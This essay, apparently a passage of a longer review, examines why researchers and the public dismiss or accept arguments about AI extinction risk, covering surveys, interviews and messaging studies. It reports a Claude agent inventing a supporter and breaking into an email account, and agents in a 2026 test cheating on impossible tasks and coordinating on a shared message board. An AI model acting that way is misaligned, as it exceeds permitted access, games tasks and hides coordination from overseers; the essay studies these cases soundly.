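Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, as algon33 recounts in *the doomers were right*. Scott Alexander criticized this kind of argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. One false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, and anyone who looks for them will find some, however rare they are. People have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and lead in gasoline. To infer anything from the record, a skeptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander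 doubts that anyone has done so or could. He admits that people on his own side make the same mistake. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one, but this shows just as little about whether superintelligence is possible.

Alexander is right about single examples, but the skeptic does not need a careful count to know that predictions of the end of civilization have failed so far. It is harder to decide which record to consult. Hinton told his audience in Toronto that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, which is also an outside view but supports concern about AI. Whether the past is reassuring depends on whether one thinks of AI as one more technology or as a more capable competitor. Choosing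 between them requires some thought about what AI is like, which the heuristic was meant to make unnecessary.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different reason for doubt. Suppose several risks each seem at first to have about a 10% chance of ending in disaster by default. If people could study each one until they understood it, they would become less worried about roughly nine in ten. Researchers can study climate change in some depth because they have reasonably reliable models and evidence from past changes in temperature, but people studying AI takeover have had to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and systems that may be very unlike future ones. Worry about the well-understood risks therefore falls while worry about AI stays where it started, and AI rises to the top of the list even if it is not especially dangerous.

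Garfinkel does not think this makes it irrational to put AI first, since a person can expect clearer thinking to probably be reassuring without being able to rule out that it would be alarming. He also explains why risk estimates differ so much. Some people seem to start near 50% and look for evidence that AI will not kill everyone, whereas he starts low and wants arguments to move him up. When the evidence is this indirect, much of the final estimate depends on the starting point, which is a reason not to put much weight on anyone's exact figure, including Christiano's. The evidence has improved since Garfinkel wrote, when his example of a present-day system was one that played video games, but it is still indirect.

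### Answering the argument

In her 2022 essay, Grace disputes the argument for AI risk step by step, which a heuristic filter lets people avoid doing. The first step is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, and she replies that systems can do this to different degrees. A thermostat pursues a temperature in a weak sense, while a system that did everything possible to keep a room at 68 degrees might build a mining empire to pay for it. Only systems toward that extreme have a reason to take control of everything, and she expects customers to prefer milder ones with fewer side effects.

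The next step in the argument is that the goals will be disastrous for people. Some writers argue that leaving a single ingredient out of human values would ruin the future. Grace compares this to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. AI systems that learn from many pictures of faces do not make that mistake, and systems that learn values from many examples might not either. She also says that short-term goals give little reason to gather power. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game will not stop to gather resources for playing better.

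Grace describes what the world might look like if each of her objections is correct, so events can count for or against them. In one of these worlds, AI systems make strategic plans but rarely do anything shocking. The Claude agent that invented a supporter and broke into an email account does not fit that description well. But it was trying to complete a challenge that people had set, which is a short-term goal, so her point about short-term goals still stands.

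The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for AI risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, for instance because scientific barriers keep AI from becoming that powerful. Someone who dismisses the case because doomsayers are usually wrong has not said which premise is false, or why.

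In an online discussion of the view that AI doom is simply ridiculous, one participant accepted heuristics of this kind for a first judgment of a field, but was annoyed by people who presented them as "slam-dunks". This participant thought that people who had engaged with the arguments should either find a real disagreement or become much more willing to think the arguments might be right. Another agreed that the technical arguments should mostly "screen off" the heuristics, meaning that the heuristics add little once someone knows the arguments.

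Someone objected that this gave the arguments too much credit, since Marxist arguments that capitalism would collapse had probably seemed strong too, and capitalism survived. The person who had started the discussion tried to estimate how much such failures should count. This person thought the risk would be something like 99% if Yudkowsky's model of AI progress was right. Because theories can fail in unexpected ways, the person gave the model a 20% chance of being right and added a 40% chance that it was wrong but AI caused a catastrophe for some other reason, for a total of about 60%. These numbers are guesses, but they show how a heuristic can still carry some weight after someone has examined an argument, as Shah found. The heuristic cannot replace that examination, because nobody could have arrived at the 99% or the 40% without thinking about how AI might go wrong.

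## What helps when explaining the risk to researchers and the public?

Krueger's posts imply some advice for anyone who thinks researchers dismiss AI takeover too quickly and wants them to look at the argument. The case should come from someone the listener respects, describe a concrete danger, and claim no more than necessary. Krueger was drawing on his own conversations. Others have since collected data on how researchers and the public react to such arguments, but hardly anyone has tested the advice directly.

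### Interviews and reading lists

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They were much more like Krueger's skeptical colleagues than the forum readers who answered his post were. Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to keep people from shutting them off, which is an example of instrumental convergence.

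The researchers were divided on both. Some of those who disagreed expected developers to solve the problem as part of their normal work, or to catch any faults in testing before release. Others thought that nobody would give a system an objective with such consequences. None of these objections is on Krueger's list, because they dispute steps in the argument, which a person can do only after hearing it. Researchers who thought humanity would never build AI with general, human-level abilities mostly said that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Their objection resembles that of Krueger's skeptic, who calls today's systems "dumb as doorknobs".

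Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for one conversation, but Gates had no comparison group and the researchers were reporting on themselves. A lasting effect also need not mean greater concern, since someone might have come away with better reasons for rejecting the argument.

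The interviews give some support to the advice about concrete cases. Of the 55 researchers who discussed whether they would work on the problem, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of them wanted to learn more or have a specific research question. Some of the others said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Such examples are easier to find now than in 2022.

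In December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns reported a pilot study in which 28 authors from major machine learning conferences rated introductory materials from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best overall. A talk by Gates and an article by Samuel Bowman, also a machine learning researcher, came next, ahead of pieces by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith came last, although people who already worry about AI tend to admire both writers.

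Comments from the pilot's 28 respondents resemble several of Krueger's heuristics. Respondents wanted to hear from AI researchers, which matches the complaint that the concern comes from outsiders. They disliked philosophical approaches and asked for empirical evidence, much as Krueger's skeptic objects that nobody can test the belief. They also wanted writers to be "realistic" and not "speculative", and some disliked the emphasis on extinction and fear, which is close to the objection that the whole idea is too extreme. The pilot is too small to show how common each complaint is, but some people evidently do make them.

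The ratings are a poor guide to what persuades people. Readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly discusses AI risk until the last of its four posts and makes no explicit claim about extinction. It was easy to agree with because it contained little to dispute. One reader remarked that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won on these measures. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the basic arguments and that people do serious research on the problem. This is still a guess, because Gates and Burns had not asked how much each piece changed anyone's mind.

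The pilot also leaves it unclear whether a respected speaker helps. Machine learning researchers wrote the favorite text, but Gates, who is not an AI researcher, did better than Russell. One reader proposed giving people the same texts with the authors' names swapped, which would separate the effect of a writer's standing from the effect of what the writer says.

The results also started a dispute about honesty. One commenter suggested introducing the subject in the least controversial way possible, so that researchers would start thinking about it and might be more receptive to the argument about extinction months later. Another found this frightening, because a technique that works equally well for true and false conclusions gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion. They wanted people to choose arguments because they are true. The first replied that they had never suggested saying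 anything untrue and would be happy for skeptics to use the same approach on them. They added that drawing attention to a topic, unlike pushing a conclusion, leaves listeners free to reach a different one.

This is a fair defense as long as the speaker doesn't hide the argument's conclusion. Krueger's method is a borderline case, because he told his colleagues almost nothing about his own estimate of the risk but did tell them he was talking about human extinction.

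### Does unfamiliarity explain the skepticism?

If researchers reject the case because they don't know it, teaching it might help. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for a connection between not knowing the case and rejecting it. He invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, to take a survey, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics. Roughly 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship program that supported Field's work.

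Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also tended to want artificial general intelligence, or AGI, sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Respondents in the second cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself and might escape control.

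Forty-two percent of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which is almost exactly the last heuristic on Krueger's list. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two figures add up to 119%, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views can be consistent, because catastrophic risks include misuse and other dangers that do not require AGI. The 77% may be too high for the field as a whole, because nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety.

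Many respondents did not know the arguments. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and the same was true of 33% for the AI alignment problem, the general problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Among the academics, 70% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, which is one of Krueger's three grounds for thinking that advanced AI could cause extinction.

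People who knew less about instrumental convergence tended to be less worried, but the connection was weak. Familiarity with the concept had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none), so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The correlation with believing that people can always turn AI off was a little stronger, at −0.30. Familiarity had almost no correlation (0.09) with agreeing that researchers should be concerned.

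Even a strong correlation would not show that teaching these concepts makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. The safety researchers in the sample would alone produce some correlation, since their job requires them to know the terms and attracts people who take the risk seriously. Testing whether teaching raises concern would require teaching a randomly chosen group and comparing it with an untaught group.

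Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind. Each respondent rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One passage was Russell's account of why advanced AI is hard to control, and another was a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

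Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not enough to show that any passage had an effect. Respondents found Russell's passage the most plausible. Field thinks people's views of AI may be too settled for a short text to change. That could be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. One respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that a vivid story can make a danger sound less real.

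Gates and Field measured influence differently, so their results don't establish that conversation works and reading does not. Gates asked people whether they had been influenced, while Field compared participants' ratings before and after, which is a stricter test. Conversation does let an interviewer answer the objection that a particular person has.

### A mathematician changes his mind about looking

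Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields Medalist, has described how he came to take the subject seriously. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) sorts arguments into layers. The first layer contains the objections that occur to people as soon as they think about an issue, the second contains the standard replies, and so on. He admits that until recently nearly all his own objections were "layer-1" arguments. He asks readers to notice that such objections have replies that they need to address, without asking them to adopt a particular view of the risk.

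In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the case for AI existential risk. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted that it would have any. The recording never came out, and Gowers suspects that he had too little to offer that would interest Yudkowsky. The conversation left Gowers at about the same layer as before.

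Gowers was partly reluctant to examine the argument. He worried that if he came to believe in, say, a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could not face his baby grandson without making a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. This resembles the forum reader's suggestion that researchers reject the argument to protect their self-image, but Gowers does not build AI for a living, and his worry was about what he would have to do if he believed the argument.

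Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, got Gowers to look into the risk. Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy of extinction scenarios with Critch, gave up mathematical research for AI safety after winning a Fields Medal in 2026. He asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of his new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he should be, and decided he ought to think harder about the question. Later, a colleague at a conference dinner gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he finished it within 24 hours.

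A concrete case then answered his objection to Yudkowsky. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. As Cheung recounts in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, one of them realized that it could leave messages for the others in a shared store of software and asked for help. That request led to a message board that roughly 1,200 agents eventually joined.

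Gowers thinks that such incidents prove that AI can have wants, by which he means behavior that it is reasonable to regard as pursuing aims, whether or not the system feels anything. Cheung sets out how this fits into his reasoning:

P(extinction) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, if it has wants) × P(it is able to, if it wants to).

Gowers now puts the first factor at practically 100%, but the incident provides much less evidence about the other two. Someone who put each of those at 10% would still estimate the risk at only 1%, the figure Krueger used to illustrate a non-trivial risk.

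Gowers's story fits Krueger's advice about respected speakers and concrete cases, but not his advice about modesty, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a very bold claim. Gowers found the book better than he had expected and remains very uncertain. He also makes a kind of argument that Krueger tried to avoid, writing that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a huge payoff is used to justify action, though the argument is stronger if the danger itself is not tiny. We can't tell from one person's recollection which of these influences mattered most.

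Other mathematicians have tried to serve as respected voices when addressing the public. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He wanted to answer people who ask whether they have heard all this before, or who suspect AI companies of creating hype. He argued that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. The organizers excluded anyone who had worked with the industry, including Terence Tao, who supported the letter and published Green's announcement on his blog. This protects the signatories from suspicion of self-interest, but a machine learning researcher could still call them outsiders.

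### Messages for the public

Ordinary people are in some ways easier to worry than researchers. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But agreeing with that statement doesn't mean someone sees AI as a pressing problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. Around 60% of people in this and other polls were concerned about losing control of AI, but AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment when people said which problems were important.

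Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes, showed people four at a time, and asked which was most likely and which least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they came fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

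The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to care about a danger unconnected to their own lives, but they did not test these explanations. Their method also does not measure persuasion, because a message can rank last and still make people more concerned.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) measured how news about AI changes people's views of its risks, using three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Some participants read five news headlines and introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, though the effect was less certain on a ten-point scale.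 Participants answered right after reading, so the experiments do not show whether the effect lasted.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly studied whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In one experiment, people rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower after reading about extinction, but this did not happen in the next. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts this as evidence about individuals, but leaves open whether the same narratives draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

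In a much smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares speak about his book at Harvard in March 2026. He talked for 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for about 35 and raised counterarguments. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

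Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. An immodest case can move people who are new to it, at least when they have chosen to spend an evening on it. But the audience was already very worried, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers had given the talk they were evaluating. Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments did not give higher estimates, so the pattern in Field's survey did not appear here.

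These experiments are a weak basis for advice. None compared a modest claim with a bold one, or the same message from different speakers. All predate September 2026, when talk of extinction reached a much larger audience. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom", as suddenly mainstream after a senior safety researcher at Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Messages that seemed remote in 2025 may no longer seem so.

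Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start by talking about jobs and children, then use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety testing before release. They acknowledge that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. The strategy also raises the question of honesty that divided readers of the pilot study, because a campaigner who mainly fears extinction would be talking about something else. It seems honest enough if the campaigner cares about both and says so.

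### Krueger's turn to the public

Krueger himself talks openly about extinction. He argued in *Facing AI extinction* (*New Scientist*, April 2023) that researchers dismiss the danger for mainly "cultural and historical" reasons. After several waves of hype had come to nothing, most of them turned to narrower tasks and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the alarm, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, though the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

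These are two of the heuristics from Krueger's list, but he was less forgiving about them here than in 2019, when he stressed that a busy person could reasonably use such rules. He was now explaining how a whole profession had gone wrong. He also used the 1% figure differently, as a risk that is frightening because it might not deter the person taking the gamble. Many people, he wrote, might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.

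Krueger has since founded Evitable, a group that raises public awareness of the risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Vennavally-Rao reported in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (2026) that Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, welcomed the call but said it did not go far enough. He wanted an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium" on developing the most advanced AI.

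Krueger already thought in 2019 that the world would have to coordinate to stop people from building unsafe systems, so his demand for a moratorium is less of a break with his earlier views than it sounds. His audience has changed more than his views have. He was then asking skeptical colleagues to grant a risk of perhaps 1% so that they would keep listening, and he is now asking governments to halt an industry. Someone who grants only the 1% may well balk at a moratorium, and nobody has tested whether hearing that demand first makes such a person more or less willing to consider the argument.
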